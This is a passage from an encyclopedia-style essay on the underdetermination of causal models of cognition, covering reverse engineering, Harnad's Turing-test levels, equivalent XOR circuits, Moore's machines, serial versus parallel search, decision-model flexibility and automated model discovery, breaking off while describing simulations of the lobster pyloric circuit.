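# Underdetermination of causal models of cognition

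## What does it mean to reverse-engineer a mind, and why can a working model be wrong?

People and other animals recognise faces, find their way home and learn from their mistakes. Researchers try to work out the mechanisms that produce these abilities from what the organism does and what they find in its brain. All the evidence they have may fit two or more incompatible accounts of the mechanism, a problem that philosophers of science call underdetermination. A model can then reproduce the evidence without error and still be wrong about how the organism works. Philosophers disagree about how common underdetermination is and how long it lasts.

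The theories at issue are causal models, which describe parts or variables and their effects on one another in enough detail to determine what would happen if someone changed any of them from outside. A correlation alone is not enough to determine this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses the example of a correlation between playing violent video games and aggression in the playground. The games might make children aggressive, aggressive children might seek out such games, or bullying might lead to both. Each of these models predicts the correlation, but they make different predictions about what would happen if a parent took the games away.

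### Capacities and mechanisms

Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, described the search for such models as reverse engineering, an industry term for inferring how an existing system works from what it does and what it is made of. His example, which Hunt (2001) quotes at length in *Dennett*, is an electronic widget. Raytheon wants to compete with General Electric, so its engineers buy several of General Electric's widgets, run them, x-ray them, take them apart and try to work out what every part is for. They ask, for instance, why certain wires are so heavy and why there is what looks like a double layer of insulation. Dennett also claimed that biology is the reverse engineering of natural systems, and that nearly everyone in artificial intelligence had long assumed the same method was right for cognitive science.

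Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, contrasts forward and reverse engineering. A forward engineer applies the laws of nature to build something with a useful capacity, such as a bridge or a furnace. A reverse engineer starts with plants, animals and people, which already have their capacities, and tries to discover how they work by designing and building systems that can do the same things. Reverse engineering therefore aims to explain a capacity, something the organism can do, rather than any particular thing it did. The explanation is a causal mechanism that would produce the capacity. Harnad (2025), in *On the “Easy Problem” (EP) vs. the “Hard Problem” (HP)*, calls the causal explanation of everything that thinking organisms can do the "easy problem", and distinguishes it from the problem of why they feel anything while doing it. He does not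 think the easy problem is easy, and he expects the solution to be a long way off.

Researchers have two kinds of evidence. Performance data record what a system does: its answers, errors, choices, response times and actions. Structure data record what is inside it: its parts, their connections and their activity. Some researchers start with the brain and work up, while others start with the mind's abilities and work down. In *Re: Forward vs. Reverse Engineering*, Harnad (1996) compares them to people who dig a tunnel from opposite sides of a mountain and cannot be sure of meeting.

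Dennett thought that a builder of artificial intelligence could use a machine to "prove, through building, that you have figured out how the human mechanism works". Miłkowski, in *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science*, also favours building, but he treats it as a negative test, in the spirit of the philosopher Fred Dretske's remark that if you can't make a thing you don't know how it works. Failure to build shows that something is missing from the model. Success shows that the model can produce the capacity, but it doesn't prove that people produce it the same way. Miłkowski borrows a distinction from Jerry Fodor here. A simulation is weakly equivalent to its target if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if the causal process in between is also the same. Only a strongly equivalent simulation explains how the target works. Modellers therefore look for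 evidence beyond right answers. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, wrote programs that solved problems as a sequence of steps, and compared those steps with the verbal reports and eye movements of people working on the same problems.

There is some reason to hope that good engineering will lead to the right mechanism, because adding constraints to a task reduces the number of solutions, and a mind has to satisfy a great many constraints. Dennett wrote that if five teams were asked to design a wooden bridge for a particular gorge and load, their designs would be very similar, since there are only so many efficient ways to use wood. But similar designs can still differ, and Dennett himself saw why organisms are harder cases than bridges. Human engineers want to avoid side effects, so they insulate subsystems from one another and give each a single function. Natural selection has no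 foresight, so it doesn't avoid side effects in this way, and those that happen to help persist. A part of an organism can therefore have several functions at once, and there may be no single answer to what it is for.

### Duhem and Quine

The worry that the same evidence can fit more than one theory is older than cognitive science. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science at the turn of the twentieth century, raised it about physics, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge. Neither separated the two problems that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls holist and contrastive underdetermination.

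Holist underdetermination concerns failed predictions. A hypothesis predicts something only in combination with other assumptions. Suppose a psychologist's model has people recognise words letter by letter. Given a few further assumptions, long words should take longer to recognise than short ones, but an experiment finds no difference. People may not read letter by letter. Or they may, but guess long words from the first few letters, or the time they need to press a key may vary so much that it hides the effect. The result shows that the model or at least one of the other assumptions is wrong, but not which.

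Astronomers have been in this position twice, with opposite outcomes. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they postulated another planet, Vulcan, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Quine argued that we can keep any belief if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that people can do this, but that nobody has shown it to be always reasonable. Quine's defenders can answer that standards of reasonableness are also beliefs we might revise, but that would not help a psychologist decide what to do next.

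Contrastive underdetermination arises when a theory and a rival both fit all the evidence, so it can occur even when every prediction succeeds. Duhem argued that even if an experiment refuted the theory that light consists of particles, it would not follow that light consists of waves, because light might be some third thing that no one has thought of. Two hypotheses in physics generally leave room for a third possibility, unlike two contradictory theorems in geometry.

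Curve-fitting illustrates the idea mathematically. If a curve y = f(x) passes through n data points, at x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then so does y = f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c, because the added term is zero at each of those points. Infinitely many curves therefore fit the data. A measurement at a new point eliminates every value of c but one, but adding a similar term with n + 1 factors again gives infinitely many curves that fit all the data. Scientists seldom choose among bare curves, so we cannot directly conclude anything from this about real theories of memory or vision, which would require an argument about mechanisms.

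### Two circuits for one function

The smallest useful example comes from logic. The function XOR, or "exclusive or", takes two inputs, A and B, and gives 1 if one or the other is 1 but not both. An engineer can build it from simpler gates in at least two ways:

- Circuit 1: (A or B) and not (A and B)
- Circuit 2: (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | Circuit 1: A or B | Circuit 1: A and B | Circuit 1: output | Circuit 2: A and not B | Circuit 2: B and not A | Circuit 2: output |
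|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The two circuits give the same output in every row, and the table covers every possible input, so we can't tell them apart from their outputs. Response times may not distinguish them either. If every gate takes equally long, and "not" counts as a gate, the longest route from input to output runs through three gates in both circuits.

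The circuits give the same answers but differ inside. Circuit 1 is in the same inner state (1 and 0) whether A alone or B alone is on, but it has separate states for both inputs on and both off. Circuit 2 has separate states for A alone and B alone, but it is in the same state when both inputs are on as when both are off. The circuits would also respond differently to tampering. If we force the first inner wire to 0, Circuit 1 always outputs 0, while Circuit 2 still outputs 1 when B alone is on. They are therefore different causal models, and at most one of them describes what is in a given box.

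An engineer who opens the box can tell which circuit it contains by turning both inputs on. The inner wires then read 1 and 1 in Circuit 1 but 0 and 0 in Circuit 2. With only A on, they read 1 and 0 in both circuits, so that measurement alone would not distinguish them. Models are therefore observationally equivalent only *for a stated kind of data*, meaning that they predict the same results for data of that kind. These two circuits are equivalent for inputs and outputs, but not for readings of the inner wires. A model is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, it is the only one compatible with the data. Here the assumption would be that the box contains one of these two circuits. Without it, the engineer would also have to consider every other way to wire an XOR.

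The same thing has happened in industry on a large scale. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to copy IBM's System/360 computers so that they could run IBM's software. Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, in *Modern Alchemy*, call two computers functionally equivalent if every program that runs on the original also runs on the copy and gives the same output for the same input. The Soviet-bloc clones were close to equivalent, but some were quite different inside. One model, the ES-1040, had a combination of memory and instruction-handling features found in no single IBM machine. It would have been a misleading guide to the inside of an IBM computer, however well it ran the software.

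Guest and colleagues are harsher, arguing that neither the kind of reverse engineering that produced the clones nor the kind that reproduces a substance, such as porcelain, can make sense of something that no one engineered. That seems to go too far, since a reverse engineer of Harnad's sort wants to know how a capacity comes about and need not suppose that a designer intended anything. But they are right that the engineers who made the clones had shortcuts that researchers studying the brain lack. Those engineers knew that their target was a digital computer, understood how people design such things, and had licences and industrial espionage to help them. Without these shortcuts, the space of possible designs is vastly larger.

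### How long does the ambiguity last?

Some ambiguity is transient, meaning that several theories fit the current evidence but later evidence will distinguish between them. Some may be permanent, because no possible evidence could do so. The XOR circuits are a transient case for anyone who can look inside them. The standard permanent case comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's physics is compatible with the universe as a whole being at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, and no measurement from within the universe could tell the difference.

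Laudan and Leplin (1991), in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination*, deny that philosophers are entitled to expect permanent cases of empirical equivalence everywhere. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises: what counts as observable depends on the instruments and knowledge of the day, theories yield observable predictions only with auxiliary assumptions, and scientists give up some of those assumptions and add new ones. A judgment of equivalence therefore always depends on the state of science at the time and may not last. For example, two models of memory that predict the same response times may predict different electrode recordings.

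Laudan and Leplin also deny that theories with the same observable consequences must have the same support. Their example is continental drift. The theory implies both that every region's climate has changed and that old iron-bearing rocks have a different magnetic alignment from recent ones. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, although that claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism. A model of some mental capacity might gain support in the same way from a well-tested theory of how neurons work, while a rival that predicts the same behaviour gains none.

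This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know in advance that two models will always be equivalent. It works less well against the more modest claim that a theory has some equivalent rival at any given time, which is enough to cause trouble even if the rival changes. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that such rivals usually exist but have not yet been conceived. John Earman adds that cosmology already contains a few serious examples of equivalent theories, and that perhaps only a lack of imagination prevents anyone from seeing more. Philip Kitcher responds that one should produce the rival before worrying about it. Laudan and Leplin accept that some theories have equivalent rivals, but they want this shown case by case, which seems a fair demand for models of cognition.

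Whether a theory is underdetermined depends on what counts as a rival to it. André Kukla constructs a rival to any theory T by supposing that everything observable is as T predicts but that T is false. In another of his constructions, powerful beings manipulate our experience so that T appears to be true. Stanford objects that this is merely Descartes's deceiving demon, which threatens every belief equally and poses no special problem for science. He also objects that the speed of the whole universe, in van Fraassen's case, is an unnecessary addition that a sensible Newtonian would leave out. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* defends the stronger view that theories with all the same observational consequences must also agree on much of their theoretical content, so their remaining differences may be minor.

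The IBM 709 used vacuum tubes and its successor, the 7090, used transistors, but both ran the same software. Are they different mechanisms for the same capacity? Miłkowski answers that if the capacity is just to execute the code, both machines have the same relevant causal organisation, and the difference between tubes and transistors doesn't matter. If the capacity also includes speed and patterns of breakdown, the model has to include the electronics, but then the two machines have different capacities. A rival to a model of cognition should therefore differ from it in the parts that produce the capacity, or in how those parts affect one another, as the two XOR circuits do and Kukla's inventions don't.

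### Harnad's levels

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranges models of the mind by how much of the evidence they must match. He begins with Alan Turing's 1950 argument that if nobody could tell a machine's written conversation from a person's, nobody would have grounds for saying that only the person thinks. He builds a hierarchy of tests around this one, and fewer models pass at each higher level.

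The lowest level, t1, consists of toy models that reproduce only a fragment of what people can do, such as playing chess. There are always more ways to produce a fragment than to produce the whole, so the choice of models is widest at this level. Harnad placed all the mind-modelling of his day here. At T2, which is Turing's own test, the candidate can correspond with anyone as a pen-pal, for a lifetime if necessary, and no one can tell it from a human being. A T3 candidate is a robot that can also deal with objects, events and people just as humans do. At T4, the candidate's internal workings must also function as a human brain does, down to the neurons and neurotransmitters, though these can be synthetic. A T5 candidate is made of the same biological molecules as a person, and no physical test can tell them apart. The evidence up to T3 is performance data, to which T4 and T5 add structure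 data.

Harnad thinks T2 is too weak, partly because of John Searle's argument that a person could carry out a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding the language. He thinks T4 is too strong, since it would require a model to copy features of the brain that may have nothing to do with cognition. He bets on T3 because people judge one another by what they do, without looking inside, and evolution too could select only for what creatures did.

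Harnad supports the bet with a thought experiment. Mind-modelling is complete, and it has produced nine successful candidates, all of whom have been your friends for forty years. Three match us only at T3, and their insides are obviously different from ours. Three more also match us at T4, so surgeons could swap parts between them and us, but they are made of synthetic materials. The last three match us at T5 and differ only in that their designers worked with three physicists who believe in different final theories of physics. One theory includes quarks that nobody could ever observe, another replaces them with something else unobservable, and the third does without either. You then learn that all nine are artificial, and Harnad asks which of them could safely lose their civil rights. He answers that none could, and concludes that T3 is decisive. Findings at T4 and T5 may give engineers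 useful clues about how to reach T3, but they do not override it.

This is a persuasive answer to the question of who has a mind, but it does not settle the question of mechanism. If the aim is to discover how *human beings* do what they do, looking inside the T3 candidates could show that they do it differently. Their designs would then be wrong as accounts of us, however well they worked. Harnad's warning still applies, because no one knows beforehand which internal differences matter. The T5 candidates are one mechanism under three theories of physics, so the ambiguity between them is a problem for physicists. Cognitive scientists should worry about the rival mechanisms at T3 and T4.

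In the 2025 exchange, Harnad asks the question again, this time supposing that there are six ways to reverse-engineer our cognitive capacities and that they all work. He says no test could show which of them, if any, is the right one, because the six are equivalent and nothing remains to adjust or try. He regards this as ordinary underdetermination, which physicists also have to accept. But whether a test remains depends on what the six solutions share. If they match people only in what people can do, an obvious remaining test is to look inside a person. If they match every observation that anyone could make, no test is left, but then somebody needs to establish that six such solutions, or even two, exist.

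### The argument

The case for saying that a working model might always be the wrong one can now go into numbered steps.

1. To explain a cognitive capacity is to give a causal model of the mechanism that produces it.
2. Researchers have to choose among causal models by the data they can get: performance data, structure data, and the results of changing parts of the system from outside.
3. Different mechanisms can produce the same data of a given kind, so a model may fit those data and be false. The XOR circuits prove this for inputs and outputs.
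4. **The step to test:** for any data that researchers can get, and any model that fits them, there is a relevantly different rival that fits them equally well and has as much support from the rest of science.
5. Therefore no data that researchers can get will show that a model is the right one.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3. Even if one kind of data cannot rule out rival mechanisms, all the obtainable data together might. The XOR example might even suggest that they would, since looking at two wires is enough to tell the circuits apart. Whether step 4 is true of brains depends on what kinds of data researchers can get from them and how many mechanisms each kind rules out.

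## How many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour?

If mechanisms can be arbitrarily complicated, infinitely many of them can produce any finite record of behaviour. The American mathematician Edward F. Moore proved an exact version of this in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). The paper also shows how much a limit on complexity would narrow down the possible mechanisms.

### Machines known only by their inputs and outputs

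Each of Moore's machines has a finite number of internal states, each with a fixed output. At every step the machine receives an input, and the input and current state together determine the next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't see the states. Moore proved that for any such machine, and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same outputs, although some further experiment would distinguish the two. This is true even if the experimenter has several identical copies of the machine to experiment on.

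Suppose someone presses a button on a box 100 times and the box's lamp stays off. The box may do nothing, or it may contain a counter that turns on the lamp at the 101st press. One more press would distinguish between these two possibilities, but it wouldn't show what happens at the 102nd.

Now suppose we know that the box has at most 100 states. The lamp was off at the start and after each of the first 99 presses, which makes 100 observations. If the box was in a different state each time, it has been through all its states and the lamp is off in every one. If it returned to an earlier state, further presses will only repeat states in which the lamp was off. Either way, the lamp will never come on.

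Moore proved that a single experiment, if it is long enough, will identify a machine completely, except for the names we give its states, when the experimenter knows the number of states and the possible inputs and outputs. The proof also assumes the experimenter knows that every state can be reached from every other and that no two states produce the same outputs under all further inputs. If the experimenter can restart the machine, it is enough to observe the first 2n − 1 outputs for every sequence of inputs, because any two machines with at most n states each that agree on these outputs will always agree.

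In this case, performance data alone can identify the mechanism, but that is of little practical use to a psychologist. In a machine with ten states, two inputs and two outputs, each state has one of 2 outputs and one of 10 successors for each input, which makes 200 possibilities per state and 200¹⁰, or about 10²³, possible machines, though many differ only in how we number the states. A brain has far more than ten states, and nobody knows a useful upper limit.

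Moore's method also identifies only a table of states, while psychologists usually want to know about the parts inside the box. The two XOR circuits have the same table because neither has any memory.

### Pictures or propositions

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about what is in the mind of someone who imagines, say, a capital R lying on its side. Some thought it was something like a picture, an array of points laid out in space. Others thought it was a set of propositions, abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "this line is straight and meets that one at a certain angle". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural evidence could never show which side was right.

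Critics of the picture theory had pointed out that people don't treat their mental images as raw patterns of light. We can call up an image of our living room by name, and when we forget part of an image, we lose a meaningful part, such as a lamp, rather than a corner of the picture. Anderson replied by designing a picture model that behaves the same way. It stores arrays of coloured dots, divided into meaningful pieces, and links them to strings of words that serve as labels. He thought the model outrageous in places, but it met the objections. He could design such a model because a format for storing information predicts no behaviour until we add the processes that use it, and a theorist can adjust those processes.

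His general argument goes as follows.

1. A theory of imagery contains a set of possible representations and three kinds of process. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into a representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response.
2. Take a second theory with a different format and a different encoding, E\*. Suppose that a function f pairs each representation in the first theory with exactly one in the second, and that it pairs the two encodings of every stimulus, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)).
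3. Give the second theory the transformation T\* = f·T·f⁻¹. In words: translate back into the first format, apply the old transformation, and translate the result into the new format.
4. Give it the decoding D\* = D·f⁻¹, which translates back and then responds as before.
5. Whenever the first system goes from a representation I to T(I), the second goes from f(I) to f(T(I)). When the first gives the response D(I), the second gives D\*(f(I)), which is the same response.
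6. If each step also takes the same time in both systems, their response times are the same too.

Anderson applied this to an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In the picture model, the mind holds a grid of 1s and 0s, rotates it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the mind holds a list of lines, lengths and angles, including one number for the orientation of the whole letter. It changes that number in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares the list with a stored one. In both models, a letter tilted twice as far takes twice as many steps.

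The proof requires the second format to preserve every distinction that the first one makes. If the second format recorded only whether a letter was upright, tilted left or tilted right, letters at 30 and 60 degrees would have the same representation, and the model could not reproduce any difference in how people respond to them. The proof also requires a way to compute f⁻¹, since otherwise nobody could specify the new processes.

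The timing condition is the hardest to meet. If the second system really carries out all three operations in T\*, it must do them in the time the first system takes for one. Anderson assumed that the second system works faster, and said that nobody knew enough physiology to rule this out. He added that a simpler process can usually do the same job as T\*. For instance, the system might change one number in a list instead of drawing a grid, turning it and describing it again.

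Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that a reversible function always connects the states of rival theories, and argued that a difference in representation can make a qualitative difference to performance. Without such a function, step 2 fails and the rest of the proof cannot proceed. Anderson had taken it as generally agreed that propositions could express all the information in a picture.

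Zenon Pylyshyn, who had also attacked the picture theory, objected that a model should be strongly equivalent to the person, not just match the person's behaviour. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports his view that researchers should choose between programs with the same behaviour mainly by "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how demanding one task is for a system compared with another. A propositional model that changed the orientation in a single jump would take no longer for a large tilt than for a small one, so longer times for larger tilts would count against it. Anderson can answer by making the change gradual, which he said was no more arbitrary than making a picture turn gradually. That seems right about the two models as he described them, but independent evidence about which operations are basic in the mind, and how long each takes, would distinguish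 them.

Anderson thought that theories of imagery could still be tested, because many models make wrong predictions and refuting one also refutes all its equivalents. However, he doubted that researchers could find the true format without decisive physiological data. Parsimony favours a single propositional code, since one set of laws would then cover words and pictures, but efficiency favours several codes. Programmers had added arrays and strings to the language LISP because its lists, which could already represent the same information, were too slow for some tasks. Anderson thought that evolution might similarly have provided separate codes for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

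### One at a time or all at once

Anderson also thought behaviour could not settle whether the mind handles several items serially (one after another) or in parallel (all at once). In 1966 Saul Sternberg had asked people to memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each additional memorised digit added about 38 milliseconds to the response time. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones serially, which would produce this constant increase.

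James Townsend, a mathematical psychologist, showed in the 1970s that a parallel search can also produce the line. Suppose all the comparisons run at the same time but share a fixed total capacity, and when one finishes, its share is divided among the rest. The average wait for the next comparison to finish is then the same however many remain, so each additional digit adds the same amount of time.

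The equivalence can be exact, as a case with two items shows. Let the time for each item be exponentially distributed, which means that its chance of finishing in the next instant is constant, however long it has been running. An item with a rate of r per second takes 1/r seconds on average. In the parallel model, work on both items begins together, at a rate of 3 for item 1 and 1 for item 2. The serial model has three rules:

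- Item 1 goes first with probability 0.75, and item 2 with probability 0.25.
- Whichever item goes first, the first stage has a rate of 4.
- The remaining item then has its own rate, 3 for item 1 or 1 for item 2.

Consider the case in which item 1 finishes at time s and item 2 at a later time t. The probability density for this pair of times is:

- Parallel: 3e^(−3s) × e^(−t)
- Serial: 0.75 × 4e^(−4s) × e^(−(t − s)) = 3e^(−3s) × e^(−t)

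If item 2 finishes first, at time s, and item 1 at t, the density is:

- Parallel: e^(−s) × 3e^(−3t)
- Serial: 0.25 × 4e^(−4s) × 3e^(−3(t − s)) = e^(−s) × 3e^(−3t)

The two models therefore give the same joint distribution of finishing times, and so the same probability of each order and the same mean time to finish both items. That mean is 1/3 + 1 − 1/4 for the parallel model and 1/4 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/3 for the serial model, which are both about 1.08 seconds. No amount of data on finishing times in this one condition could distinguish the models.

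But the serial model assumes, oddly, that item 2 takes a quarter of a second on average if it goes first and a full second if it goes second. In a plainer serial model, item 2 would average a second in either position, so the first finish would come later on trials when item 2 went first. In the parallel model, the first finish comes after a quarter of a second on average, whichever item finishes first. An experimenter who could measure both finishing times could therefore tell the parallel model from the plainer serial one, but most experiments record only the final response. A serial model matches the parallel one exactly only if an item's processing speed can vary with its position, and a theorist should have a reason for assuming that it does.

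### Slowing one process at a time

Townsend later helped to develop a way round the problem. Townsend and Nozawa (1995), in *Spatio-Temporal Properties of Elementary Perception*, analysed experiments that make each of two processes fast or slow independently of the other. A person might watch for two dots of light, for example, while the experimenter makes each dot bright or dim. This gives four conditions: both processes fast, only the first slow, only the second slow, and both slow. The experimenter then computes a contrast among the four mean response times M, where the two letters give the speeds of the first and second process:

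(M_slow,slow − M_slow,fast) − (M_fast,slow − M_fast,fast)

The contrast measures whether slowing the second process delays the response by more, less or the same amount when the first process is slow as when it is fast. Suppose that the time each process takes is exponentially distributed, with a rate of 2 when fast and 1 when slow. The person may respond as soon as one process finishes or wait for both. For the serial version in which the person responds after one, assume the two processes are equally likely to go first.

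| Architecture | Both fast | One slow | Both slow | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, respond after one | 0.25 s | 0.33 s | 0.50 s | +0.08 s |
| Parallel, wait for both | 0.75 s | 1.17 s | 1.50 s | −0.08 s |
| Serial, respond after one | 0.50 s | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0 |
| Serial, wait for both | 1.00 s | 1.50 s | 2.00 s | 0 |

Given suitable rates, any of these architectures could produce any one of the mean times in the table, so a single mean does little to distinguish them. The sign of the contrast, however, doesn't depend on the rates. It is positive for independent parallel processes when the first to finish triggers the response, negative for them when the person waits for both, and zero for both serial systems.

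The whole distribution of response times yields more. Let S(t) be the probability that the person has not yet responded at time t. The experimenter can compute the same contrast with S(t) in place of the mean, for every t:

[S_slow,slow(t) − S_slow,fast(t)] − [S_fast,slow(t) − S_fast,fast(t)]

For a serial system that stops after one process, the curve is zero at every moment. For a serial system that completes both, the curve is negative and then positive, and its mean is zero. The curve can also distinguish a parallel race from a system in which both dots contribute to a single running total. Both have a positive mean contrast, but the curve for the single-total system dips below zero before it rises.

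Townsend and Nozawa's test excludes the serial mimic by assuming selective influence, which means that changing one item affects the duration of its own process and leaves the other alone. In the earlier example, the parallel rates were 3 and 1, so the mimic's first stage had a rate of 4 and item 1 went first with probability 0.75. If an experimenter halves the speed of item 1, from 3 to 1.5, the mimic has to change its first-stage rate to 2.5 and that probability to 0.6. Slowing item 1 would therefore also slow the work on item 2 whenever item 2 went first, which the assumption rules out. The test also requires each change to shift the whole distribution of the item's processing time towards longer times, not just raise the average.

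Selective influence is a substantial assumption, because a dim dot might, for example, draw attention away from the other dot and so slow both processes. Researchers can check some of the assumption's consequences, such as whether dimming one dot makes slow responses more common at every point in time, but passing this check does not prove the assumption. Still, given an assumption about what an experimental change affects, performance data can sometimes separate mechanisms with the same mean times.

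### Models that could fit any choice

Many psychologists explain quick decisions as a gradual build-up of evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence for one option over the other fluctuates randomly while drifting towards one of two boundaries, and the person chooses the option whose boundary it reaches first. In another family of models, each option has its own accumulator, which fills at a steady rate during a trial, and the person chooses the option whose accumulator reaches a threshold first. The rates vary from trial to trial, usually according to a normal distribution. Both kinds of model predict what people choose and how long they take.

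In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) argued that models of choice reaction time can fit any pattern of choices and times if we assume nothing about how their rates are distributed across trials. Suppose each option has an accumulator, and the first to reach a threshold of 1 determines the choice. An accumulator that fills at rate v finishes after 1/v seconds. If someone chose the left-hand option after half a second, we can give the left accumulator a rate of 2 on that trial and the right one a rate of 1. Choosing rates this way for every trial reproduces the data perfectly. Models with different accounts of how evidence builds up can therefore all fit the same data and make the same predictions as one another.

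They concluded that much of the explanation of the data comes from the distributions, which most modellers treat as technical details. A good fit would then partly support the choice of a normal distribution, which may have no psychological basis, rather than the idea that evidence accumulates.

Heathcote, Wagenmakers and Brown replied in the same year, in *The Falsifiability of Actual Decision-Making Models*. They found the main result unsurprising, since a model with unlimited flexibility can fit anything, and said this was why nobody had proposed such a model. The models psychologists use have restricted distributions and can be falsified. They also denied that the distributions explain the success of existing models.

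The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about what it applies to. Heathcote and colleagues are right that a model with a fixed form of distribution is testable. For example, if the modeller also lets only the threshold change when people are told to hurry, the model cannot produce some patterns of data. But Jones and Dzhafarov show that the statement "evidence accumulates to a threshold" alone predicts almost nothing about choices and response times. As in Anderson's argument, the data test a combination of assumptions, and finding out which of them accounts for the model's success takes further work.

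### What a good fit is evidence for

The philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that a shared mathematical model is strong evidence for a shared mental process. Researchers have fitted the drift-diffusion model to the choices of fruit flies as well as people, and she infers that fruit flies make decisions. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, replies that a good fit on its own is not strong evidence for any particular process even in people, so it can't show that flies and people share one.

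Some successful models may not describe a process at all. In a study Paul Hoffman published in 1960, people judged the intelligence of 100 individuals from nine facts about each, including their high-school rating and their mother's education. A weighted sum of the facts predicted the judgments accurately. People may multiply and add in their heads, but Hoffman did not claim this. Models in which people follow simple rules of thumb and ignore some of the facts also fit judgments of this kind, sometimes better.

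One remedy is to require models to predict more than the response. Gamboa adopts a proposal by Jana Jarecki, Jolene Tan and Mirjam Jenny that a process model must also predict something about the stage between stimulus and response, such as what people attend to, how long they take or which kinds of error they make. This would distinguish two models that predict the same choices but different response times.

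Even so, some rival models pass the same tests. Sebastian Bitzer and colleagues built a model in which the brain predicts what each possible stimulus would look like, compares the predictions with noisy input, and updates the probability of each alternative by Bayes's rule until one is high enough. The drift-diffusion model describes a different process, in which evidence drifts towards a boundary, and has a different number of parameters. Yet under certain assumptions, researchers can translate the parameters of either model into parameters of the other, and the two then predict the same choices and the same distributions of response times. To distinguish the models, Bitzer and colleagues pointed out that theirs also describes how the brain turns sensory input into evidence, which the drift-diffusion model leaves out. Later work by the same group found that describing the input more precisely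 improved the fit.

A better fit can also be misleading. Every real data set contains random error, and a sufficiently flexible model will fit that error too. It can therefore fit the data better than the model that generated them, and then do worse on new data. Statisticians have developed methods that penalise extra parameters, but as Gamboa notes, these often select different models, and no method is best in all circumstances.

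Gamboa concludes that these are at most cases of "practical" underdetermination, which may be transient. They don't show that every model has a rival that will fit all the data researchers could ever get.

### Searching for models by computer

Until recently, people wrote nearly all cognitive models by hand, so the known rivals were limited to those a few researchers had thought of. Computers can now search much more widely. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro et al., 2025) used a large language model to write short programs that predict an individual's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. The system fitted each program to some data, tested it on other data, and gave the better programs back to the language model to improve. The data came from people, rats and fruit flies choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards. For all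 three species, the search found programs that predicted the choices better than the best existing models.

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models*, Rmus and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a description of a task and some participants' data, and asked it to propose models as code. Its models matched or beat the best in the literature on tasks that involved learning, decision-making, planning and memory. In *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead trained networks with only one to four units on the choices of individual people and animals. These networks predicted behaviour in reward-learning tasks better than standard models of similar size.

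These results support Kyle Stanford's suspicion that scientists often fail to think of serious rivals to their theories. Psychologists had worked on reward learning for decades, yet an automated search still found better models. However, the new models predict better than the old ones rather than equally well, which gives us a reason to reject the old ones. The results are therefore also an example of using data to choose between theories.

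The searches do not show how many equally good models exist. They select for high scores, and a researcher who keeps only the best program may never examine those that scored almost as well, which may include both real rivals and the same mechanism written differently. A search that finds no rival can rule one out only if it has covered every program up to some limit, much as Moore needed a limit on the number of states.

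Automated search could still help reduce the ambiguity it reveals. If ten programs have nearly equal scores, a researcher can compute which sequence of rewards would make their predictions differ most, and use that sequence in the next experiment. The results would eliminate some of the programs, but could not separate any that predict the same choices and response times for every possible sequence. A researcher would have to measure what happens inside the organism to separate those.

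## Do data on the brain's structure and activity single out one mechanism?

An engineer who opens the XOR box can identify the circuit by reading two wires, but only because she already knows it is one of two circuits. Neuroscientists have many more candidates, and they can measure only part of what would distinguish them. A neural circuit small enough for researchers to have mapped its connections shows most clearly how far their measurements narrow the choice.

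### The same rhythm from different circuits

Lobsters and crabs have a small cluster of neurons, the stomatogastric ganglion, that drives the muscles of the stomach. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group (one AB neuron and two PD neurons) fires first, then the single LP neuron, then several PY neurons. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the properties of these neurons and the strengths of their connections to produce this rhythm.

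They simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, all of which behaved realistically in isolation. The circuit has seven synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths between zero and 100 nanosiemens, a unit of electrical conductance. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations.

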